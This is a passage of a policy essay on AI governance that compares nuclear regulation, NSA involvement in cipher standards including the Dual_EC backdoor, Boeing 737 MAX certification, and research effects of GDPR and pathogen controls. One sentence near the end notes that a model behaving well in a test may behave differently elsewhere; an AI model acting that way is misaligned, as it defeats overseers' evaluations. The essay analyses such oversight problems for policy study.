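Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to learn about governing AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- The early development of a powerful technology, including the secrecy of the wartime bomb project and the failed plans for international control after 1945.
- International security, such as whether countries could deter one another from racing to build superintelligent AI.
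- International institutions and agreements, including proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.
- Domestic safety regulation, where researchers look at how agencies such as the NRC inspect plants, investigate accidents and assign liability.

Hatz argues that most lessons from nuclear history don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology, in reply to critics who say the two are too different for the history to be useful. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, which help them state exactly how AI differs. It also contains failures to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Researchers also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

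The reply is persuasive but limited. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is unsurprising that they found some. An analogy can also help generate ideas without being a good way to predict results. The core cooling dispute is a good reason to ask who controls the budget for AI safety research, but it doesn't show how likely officials are to misuse that control.

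The Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear research because the government had developed the technology first and owned the laboratories. It could delay an experiment by moving money and hide a result by telling its contractors to keep quiet. Private companies developed frontier AI and hold most of the models, computing power and unpublished test results, so a company could hide an unfavorable finding more easily than an agency could. Governments also have less need to attract AI companies into the market with subsidies and liability caps, although a government that fears losing a race may still regulate them lightly.

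Software is also much easier to copy than a power station. The AEC could issue one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, and its inspectors always knew where the reactor was. Regulators cannot recall an open-weight model by revoking a permit after its release. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling advanced chips instead, much as governments control uranium, but they also describe chips as harder to detect and a leaked model as having no close nuclear equivalent.

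However, copying makes AI models easier to test. The Idaho researchers had to use a nine-inch substitute because nobody could repeatedly drain the water from a working power station. An evaluator can run thousands of tests on the actual AI model, or an identical copy, without damaging it. Disputes about whether a small experiment applies to the full-sized product should be easier to settle if the developer gives the evaluator access.

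AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology did. Reactor designs grew about fivefold within a few years, outpacing the safety research, and LOFT was still unfinished a decade after work began. But the reactors it was meant to help regulate would run for decades, so even late results were useful. Developers now replace their leading AI models within months, so a safety test that took ten years would be about models nobody used any more. Officials who wanted to avoid an inconvenient result might only need to delay the research briefly, rather than cancel it.

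## What do cryptography and aircraft certification show?

The Atomic Energy Commission both sponsored and regulated the nuclear industry, so its record mixes state direction with favours to companies. Two other American cases separate the two more clearly. In cryptography, the National Security Agency (NSA) helped write the standards that protect people's messages, although part of its job is to read such messages. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing employees do most of the checks on a new Boeing aircraft.

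### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher that banks, companies and civilian agencies could use. IBM offered a design, the NSA advised on it privately, and in 1977 the bureau adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES puts each block of a message through 16 rounds of scrambling, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round it replaces small groups of bits with others from fixed tables called S-boxes.

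The weak part of the Data Encryption Standard was its short key. An attacker with no better method can try every key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. According to a declassified history of the NSA, the agency wanted 48 bits, which would have made the search 256 times easier. IBM wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. Critics noticed the problem immediately, and the National Bureau of Standards recorded that some participants at its own workshop thought 56 bits was too short. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

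Some people also had a more serious fear, that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the S-boxes. The bureau published these tables but not the reasons for their design, and Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, recalls an outcry over the NSA's "invisible hand". A Senate committee investigated in 1978 and cleared the NSA of improper involvement, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, but the committee kept its full findings secret, so the doubts remained.

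Outsiders got a better answer in 1990, when *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir) described a way to attack ciphers like DES by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference spreads. Some differences are more likely under some keys than others, so enough pairs reveal the key. The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. An improved attack later worked on the full 16-round DES, but only if the victim encrypted about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

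This was deliberate. IBM researchers had discovered the same attack in 1974, and the NSA had asked them to keep it secret, according to the journalist Steven Levy, cited in WikiEyeTracking's *Data Encryption Standard*. The S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random tables would have. Richard George, who evaluated DES for the NSA in the 1970s, told Route Fifty (*NSA reveals its secret*, 2011) that the agency had wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible because American banks and the government would depend on it. He added that the short key had no planned replacement because nobody had expected DES to last so long.

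George's account of the S-boxes is believable, but it doesn't explain why the NSA asked for a 48-bit key. An agency that wanted a cipher only it could afford to break would also have strengthened the S-boxes and asked for a short key. Outsiders could judge the key length from the start because it was public. They took 16 years to recognise the secret improvement to the S-boxes, and the NSA got little credit for it in the meantime.

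### Export limits, free speech and the Clipper chip

The US government also kept strong encryption from foreigners by treating it as a munition. In the early 1990s, software companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products only if the keys were about 40 bits long. Trying every possible 40-bit key takes 1/65,536 as much work as trying every DES key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with idle university computers.

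The government relaxed most of the limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000, but many servers still supported the weaker export-grade keys. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, which made some browsers and websites use those keys. The policy was aimed at foreigners, but it was still exposing Americans to attack.

Another Berkeley student, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department insisted on a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the court could decide. Software companies had also lobbied hard against the limits, because foreign competitors were selling strong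 encryption products that they couldn't. Although the companies were pressing to loosen a security rule, most cryptographers thought they were right.

The ruling helps AI developers less than it may seem. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. That is true of published research software, but nobody reads a model's billions of trained parameters to learn its author's ideas. The export controls on Fable 5 also covered access to a running service, which is even less like publishing code.

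In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach and proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each chip also sent a short block of data that let officials recover the key for the call, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

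The government invited five outside experts to examine the Skipjack cipher, and they found no significant flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the system around the cipher, which the experts had not been asked to review. The check on the block of data that gave the government access was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until a false one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The user could then use the NSA's strong cipher without giving the government access. Few people had wanted to buy a telephone with a government key in it even before this, and the administration soon gave up on the chip.

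### The random numbers that someone could predict

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers doesn't need to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, which the standard printed without saying how anyone had chosen them. The generator holds a secret number s. It makes its visible output from s × Q and its next secret number from s × P. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which

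P = d × Q

That person can multiply the output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the generator's next secret number, and so all its later output. (The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.) Working out d from the points alone was computationally infeasible.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They couldn't say whether the NSA knew d, and NIST left the generator in the standard. Six years later, Edward Snowden leaked documents that suggested deliberate sabotage. Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* says the documents describe how the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014) reports that the NSA had also paid the security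 company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

NIST immediately advised against using Dual_EC and dropped it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It made the removal final in 2015, by which time someone else had exploited the same weakness. In December 2015 the equipment maker Juniper disclosed that an intruder had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the changes included a different Q. An intruder who knew the matching d could read traffic that passed through the firewalls.

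Open review exposed the flaw in Dual_EC within about a year, but the outside researchers who found it had no power over the standard, and NIST acted only after a leak. In 2014, NIST's outside advisers recommended that the agency hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and refuse it when necessary.

### Should anyone trust a classified test?

The NSA now has a similar role in AI, since its classified tests determine which models President Trump's June 2026 order covers. The agency used private knowledge to strengthen the DES standard and apparently to weaken Dual_EC. Its public assurances sounded much the same both times, so outsiders can learn very little from an assurance that an AI test is sound.

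But the case for secrecy is stronger for an AI test than for a cipher. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, and publishing it lets thousands of people look for mistakes. A test of hacking ability becomes less useful once developers can train a model on the questions, and some of the questions might help a hacker. Officials could still publish the threshold, the general method and each model's result, which would let outsiders notice if two similar models were treated differently. They could also let cleared experts from outside the agency repeat the tests, though Clipper showed that the value of such a review depends heavily on what the experts may examine.

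The NSA also has no obvious motive to weaken AI tests like the one it had to weaken ciphers, which let it read more messages. A more likely abuse would be to stretch the definition of a covered model to get early access to one it wants to use itself. Nothing public suggests that it has done so.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could compete, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. It has relied on manufacturers' employees to help it do this for more than 50 years. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how this arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the system it introduced between 2005 and 2009, Boeing appointed and managed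 about 1,500 representatives, who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid their salaries, and most of their communication with the FAA went through Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

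The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

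The House committee's Democratic staff found that Boeing's representatives had known about several of the dangers:

- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
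- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative went along with this.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the new version. In Boeing's own survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure".

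The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the watchdog found that the delegation system didn't make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

### Was the FAA captured or misled?

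The committee's staff called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture", but that doesn't seem quite right for MCAS itself. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That is deception rather than capture, even if weak oversight made it easier, because officials can't give in to a company over a danger they don't know about.

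Other episodes fit the charge of capture better. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The FAA also let Boeing leave out of the MAX a modern system that helps pilots rank simultaneous warnings, though every other current Boeing airliner had one. In its slides for that request, Boeing discussed "how to structure our cost story". Boeing sought this exception deliberately and saved money by getting it. The rules allow an exception when the cost is out of proportion to the safety benefit, so Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that this one was against the public interest. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

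### Could the FAA have done without delegation?

Weeks after the second crash, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades". He estimated that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself (rdnewsnow, *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets*, 2019). The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

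Elwell's staffing estimate is a strong argument against ending delegation. It is a weaker defence of how the MAX was certified, because the FAA didn't need 10,000 people to review one new flight system itself. The accident figures count deaths on American airlines, so they exclude both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines abroad, and would exclude any further crashes like them. Better training, air traffic control and engines also helped to reduce accidents. Still, the record shows that flying can be very safe under heavy delegation, and critics who want to abolish delegation have to explain that.

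Congress kept delegation in its December 2020 reform but tightened the terms. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the law restricted the delegation of key safety features, required the FAA to approve each company representative directly, and authorised fines for supervisors who pressured them. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) adds that the FAA must assign its own safety advisers to the representatives and audit each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years. Manufacturers also had to set up confidential reporting for employees.

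The law didn't quickly fix Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and an expert review required by the law made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The FAA has since returned one power it took from Boeing after the crashes, the right to certify each finished MAX as airworthy. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternating weeks. FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets over eight months, and the agency returned the job to Boeing in July 2026. The comparison was sensible, but Boeing knew it was being evaluated, and checking finished aircraft is easier than judging a new design.

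### Evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access." They would not be on the developer's payroll, so they would avoid the most obvious pressure that Boeing's representatives faced. But those representatives had excellent access and knew about the ten-second test. The FAA apparently didn't know about it, because the representatives had no duty to report it and no easy way to do so. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to tell the government about a problem could end up in the same position, however much access they have.

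The government also has to understand what companies tell it. An FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". AI developers have a similar advantage over officials, and they too can save themselves work by describing a major change as a small one. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a developer might avoid a public report by calling a much more capable model an update.

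The comparison with aviation is weakest on standards. The FAA had detailed rules for aircraft, and even its mistaken four-second assumption was specific enough for a test to contradict it. AI has few agreed standards that specific, so a government that relied on evaluators would often let them decide both what counts as safe and whether a model meets that standard. Aviation also had regulators in other countries who could act independently, and China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Europe's AI Office could act independently on an American model, but only if it had the staff and evidence to disagree with the US government.

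## Do regulations change what researchers and inventors work on?

The Atomic Energy Commission changed reactor research by moving money from one project to another. Governments can also influence research without controlling budgets, because a rule that makes one kind of product more expensive gives companies a reason to invent a different kind. Economists call this directed technical change: prices and rules affect which technologies people invent as well as how many.

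AI safety rules are too new for anyone to have measured this effect properly. The nearest evidence comes from carbon prices, the EU's privacy law and American controls on dangerous pathogens.

### How a carbon price redirects inventors

Suppose a carmaker has one team of engineers, who could develop either a more powerful petrol engine or a better battery. The company expects to earn $12 million from the engine and $10 million from the battery, so it chooses the engine. Then the government puts a price on carbon emissions. Petrol cars cost more to run, fewer people want powerful ones, and the expected earnings from the engine fall to $9 million. The company now chooses the battery. It may file as many patents as before, but for a cleaner technology. Later teams can build on that work, so even temporary support can have lasting effects, as the Navy's early support did for light-water reactors.

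In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) cite studies of the car industry and the EU's carbon market in which carbon prices shifted patenting from combustion to clean technologies. They note that targeted subsidies accompanied the carbon market, so the carbon price may not explain the whole shift.

A carbon price works well partly because it applies to the harm itself. A company that invents a way to emit less also pays less. Most AI safety rules apply to something easier to measure, such as paperwork or computing power. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for instance, gives a developer some reason to look for ways to train a model with fewer operations. Training below the threshold would free the developer from certain duties without making the model less dangerous.

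### Can a rule pay for itself?

In the 1990s the business economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed regulation can prompt inventions that cover some or all of the cost of complying with it. There is some evidence for the weak version of this Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts some innovation, but the strong version, that it makes companies more competitive, remains contested.

One objection to the strong version is that companies shouldn't need a law to make them do something profitable. One reply is that large organisations put off disruptive changes even when the changes would pay. This reply fits a study described in Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Five years later, the major American financial companies with the most business in Europe had invested more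 in AI than the others, apparently because the law had forced them to put their data in order. But the study covered only 11 companies, all with far more money and legal expertise than an ordinary firm.

The GDPR's effect on German firms is harder to interpret. Up to 2020, it had not reduced their total innovation, but sales from entirely new products fell by 0.9%, while sales from products that were new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Porter's supporters could count the increase as a success, but Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that many firms were redesigning products to comply with the law, since even firms that complained about the GDPR showed the same pattern. Such a redesign can count as an innovation in a survey without being worth more to customers.

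The GDPR also created a market for software that tracks personal data and documents compliance. American companies came to dominate that market, so European firms gained little from the inventions the regulation had prompted.

### What happened to AI patents after the privacy law?

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must also specify its purpose in advance and keep the data to a minimum. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. These requirements and fines make personal data more expensive to use, so the theory of directed technical change predicts a shift towards AI that needs less of it.

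Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) tested this in *Data-Biased Innovation*, using patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They sorted AI patents by how much data each method needs. They classed deep learning, which trains neural networks on large numbers of examples, as data-intensive. The data-saving methods included systems that follow written rules, transfer learning (which adapts a model trained for another task) and synthetic (computer-generated) data. They then compared applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after the law. If both groups would have changed in the same way without the law, the difference in how they changed is the law's effect.

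The more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, and EU-based firms accounted for most of the shift. Total AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen.

The effects were small. According to a passage from the research quoted in the blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, the change was about 1% for all exposed applicants. For those based in the EU, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5. Martin and von Grafenstein report these figures as percentages, and add that EU firms' total AI patenting fell by 1.1%. The units make some difference. If half of a firm's AI patents were data-intensive, a fall of 1.5 percentage points would reduce that share to 48.5%, while a fall of 1.5% would reduce it only to 49.25%.

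Inventors worldwide were moving strongly towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s, and the GDPR slowed European firms' move only slightly. American companies stayed well ahead in data-saving AI despite the GDPR. According to the European Patent Office, Europe's share of neural network patent applications has stayed at around 35% since 2017, with a slight drop in the latest year. A large retreat from data-intensive AI would probably have reduced that share much more.

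Governments may be able to change patent counts much more by funding research than by regulating it. Frey and colleagues found that Chinese universities filed 86% of the world's university AI patents, compared with 3% for American universities. These shares are a poor measure of the patents' quality, but the gap between them is far larger than any effect of the GDPR.

### Why established firms became more dominant

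Frey and colleagues also found that the GDPR strengthened the position of established companies in AI. One likely reason is that these companies already have customers they can ask for data. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that asked its customers to renew their consent. The share who agreed to at least some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% let the company share their data with third parties. A startup with few customers often depends on data that other companies share.

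Similarly, a study of California's privacy law found that after the law restricted trade in personal data, companies that made voice-controlled AI products did better if they had plenty of their own customer data. In Europe, investors also became more cautious, and the number of monthly venture capital deals fell by 22–25% relative to the United States and earlier trends. The effects were larger for young companies and those that relied on data.

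Established firms didn't have to lobby for the GDPR to benefit in this way, so their gain is not evidence of capture. They may not have been better off overall. Frey and Presidente, in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that the law reduced the profits of companies that targeted European consumers by raising their costs. A large company can gain an advantage over its rivals and still earn less than it would have without the rule.

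### No decline compared with what?

Tomić and Dragičević reached a much more favourable conclusion about EU regulation. They used data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the GDPR, the AI Act and the package of climate policies called the European Green Deal. None of the three led to an absolute fall in the EU's patenting. The table shows how much average annual applications grew from the period before each set of rules to the period after.

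| Rules | Patents counted | Periods compared | EU growth | US growth | EU growth, filtered for quality | US growth, filtered for quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal | Climate technologies | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act | Core AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

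These results are more compatible with those of Frey and colleagues than they seem. For the GDPR, Tomić and Dragičević counted patents on security and encryption, which a privacy law should encourage, while Frey and colleagues counted AI patents, some of which the law should discourage. Both could be right if companies moved engineers from AI to security and encryption. Similarly, growth in climate technologies shows that the Green Deal didn't suppress the inventions it was meant to promote, but it doesn't show what happened to the rest of European research.

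The AI Act result provides almost no evidence about the Act itself, because the "after" period covers only 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The EU adopted it in 2024.

Patenting is unlikely to fall in a booming field, so the lack of a decline is weak evidence that a rule did no harm. If European security patents had grown as fast as American ones, Europe would have filed about a fifth more of them than it did. The United States is an imperfect comparison, though, because American firms that serve Europeans must also obey the GDPR. Patents in both climate technology and AI also grew slightly faster in the rest of the world than in the EU.

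Frey and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing applicants rather than whole economies. But the most exposed applicants are often European, and Europe differed from America in other ways after 2018. By 2020, AI investment had more than doubled in the United States but stagnated in Europe. Martin and von Grafenstein use this divergence to criticise *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which found that, relative to earlier trends, European firms stored 26% less data than American firms after the GDPR. The gap was largest among manufacturers, which probably use less personal data than most service companies, so the American AI boom may explain much of the difference.

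The quality filter changes the GDPR result most. EU security patents grew much more slowly than American ones without the filter, but much faster with it. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the law discouraged low-value applications while better inventions flourished. But their filter keeps patents whose applicants came from more than one country or whose inventors came from at least three. This measures how international a project was, which is only loosely related to the invention's quality, and it excludes even excellent inventions whose applicants and inventors all came from one country.

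Subsidies make the other two cases hard to interpret. The Green Deal came with a €1 trillion investment plan, and the EU paired the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips, among other funding. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate the effects of regulation and funding but couldn't, because the two rose together so closely. They therefore treat the GDPR, which had no matching subsidies, as the cleanest test of regulation alone. The GDPR is also the only one of the three cases in which the EU fell behind the United States in the unfiltered figures.

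A further test of the GDPR compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a mix of 70% United States and 30% Japan that had followed a similar path before the law. Afterwards, the real EU's share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points below the synthetic one's. But in the same test on 11 countries outside the EU, two ranked ahead of the EU, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Companies may also react before a law takes effect. European AI patents tracked the growing number of EU policy documents about AI more closely than they tracked the date of the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević take this as a sign that inventors respond to long-term government commitment. That's possible, but officials also write more about a technology when it is booming.

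Critics also worry that strict rules drive researchers abroad. Tomić and Dragičević found the opposite in AI patents, where European companies used American inventors more often than American companies used European ones. However, they classified inventors by where they lived. A German researcher who had already moved to California would count as American, so this test would miss much of the emigration.

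*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025) is a smaller study, written as a bachelor's thesis at Lund University. It found no significant change in AI patenting or in the share of data-saving methods in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands compared with Canada and Israel.

The GDPR probably shifted European AI research a little and held it back somewhat, without causing a collapse. Martin and von Grafenstein judge that it significantly harmed innovation as a whole, partly because, in surveys, many German firms blamed it for failed or abandoned projects. Firms may overstate such complaints, but most of the patent data end in 2021 and would miss harm that built up later.

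This evidence doesn't show that loosening the rules would let Europe catch up. Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, and much more to Europe's fragmented capital markets, its mix of industries and its lower public funding. Their measure of regulation is a general index, so it can't isolate the effect of privacy or AI law. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) also casts doubt on the EU's plans to weaken the rights of AI users.

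### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research?

American controls on pathogens resemble AI safety rules more closely than a privacy law does, because they are meant to keep a dangerous technology from people who would misuse it. In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a supplier. No law stopped him from owning them. Congress responded by regulating shipments of a set of dangerous pathogens and toxins called "select agents". After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, two more laws barred certain people from handling select agents and made laboratories register any they held.

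*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. It uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list, as a control, which gives an idea of how the cost of research would have changed without the laws. The figures in the first two columns below are from *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015).

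| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole change. If a general trend affected all three organisms equally, removing it leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

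Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Funding for select agents surged after 2001, and a surge can reduce the number of papers per dollar even without new laws. Laboratories have to buy equipment and train staff before they publish anything, and the extra money may go to less promising projects. Morse adds that the study didn't account for changes in the type of research, or for the rising cost of animals and of experiments in high-security laboratories. These objections are sound, although Morse helped lead the committee that designed the first controls and so has some interest in defending them.

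Researchers' accounts suggest that the laws caused at least part of the increase. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, got clearance for a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to begin training in a less secure one. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules, which went beyond the federal ones.

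Despite the cost, scientists published more papers on select agents each year, and new authors and more institutions joined the field. Research didn't concentrate in a few institutions that could afford to comply, though Dias and colleagues had expected it to. More of the field's authors left than in *Klebsiella* research, however, and American anthrax researchers wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues in work that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. Collaboration with foreigners on Ebola grew.

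The government had made this research harder to do while paying for much more of it, and the money seems to have affected the number of researchers more than the rules did. Funding may also have kept the field from becoming more concentrated, as AI did in Europe after the GDPR. Without the extra money, the same rules might well have driven out smaller laboratories.

### Did the redirected work make anyone safer?

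Patents are easy to count, but they don't show whether anyone used the invention. Patent counts also miss methods that companies publish or keep secret instead of patenting. Paper counts have similar limits, since a negative result and a new vaccine can each count as one paper.

Even an accurate count of inventions wouldn't show whether a rule had reduced the harm it targeted, just as a count of AI safety papers wouldn't show whether models had become safer. A company can still use data-saving AI, which learns from fewer examples, to profile people. The evidence on online tracking is more direct but not very encouraging. On European news sites, the number of third-party cookies fell from about 87 to 32 when the GDPR took effect, then rose to 58. Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the law made tracking easier to refuse but reduced it only a little, partly because regulators tolerated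 doubtful ways of obtaining consent.

A rule can also reduce one harm while slowing research that would reduce another. Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025) quotes a study which found that, after the GDPR, drug companies that had relied on EU trial sites started fewer clinical trials and enrolled fewer patients. Patients may have lost treatments, but nobody has compared that possible loss with the gain in privacy.

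Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of the pathogens regulated as select agents, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. No comparable records exist from before the laws, so these figures can't show that the laws prevented anything. Registration also does little against an authorised insider, and investigators traced the 2001 anthrax to a federal laboratory. Anyone with some training in microbiology can collect many of the listed pathogens from nature. Still, 93.4% of the researchers who answered one survey thought the government should regulate these agents.

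Morse also discusses a warning from the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the controls could slow work on vaccines and treatments, and so leave the public more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. Counting papers per million dollars can't show whether they were right, because a single paper that led to a working Ebola vaccine could matter more than all the others the rules delayed.

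## Have governments changed what AI safety researchers study?

American pathogen research changed because the government both made it harder to do and paid for much more of it. Governments can do the same with AI safety research. They can also rewrite their own institutes' instructions and help decide who studies a model before its release.

The main worry is that governments might draw technical researchers towards measuring dangerous capabilities and away from alignment. Capability testing measures, for example, whether a model could help someone hack a power grid or grow a virus. Alignment research studies what a model is trying to do and how to give it the goals its developers intended. Officials might favour capability testing because they worry about national security and like clear measurements. Researchers can measure capabilities with a set of tasks, but they have no agreed way to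 measure alignment, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

### What NIST stopped asking for

In November 2023, NIST invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a research consortium attached to the new US AI Safety Institute. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed 17 areas of expertise that members could offer. The version NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11.

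| Change | Areas of expertise |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | Data, measurement, governance, system design, deployment, testing methods, explainability and interpretability, workforce skills, psychometrics, economic analysis |
| Dropped | AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |

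NIST has also replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so it now wants experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology".

Some of these cuts predate the new list. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the consortium's members. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April, President Trump's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. In July, the White House told NIST in its AI plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*.

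The consortium's work seems to have changed less than its vocabulary. NIST set up six task groups when it relaunched the consortium in May 2026. One, which even has "Bias Effects" in its name, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. The government was therefore still studying misinformation, at least where it could mislead an intelligence analyst. Another group, on chemical and biological security, revives one from the Biden years, so the interest in security isn't new.

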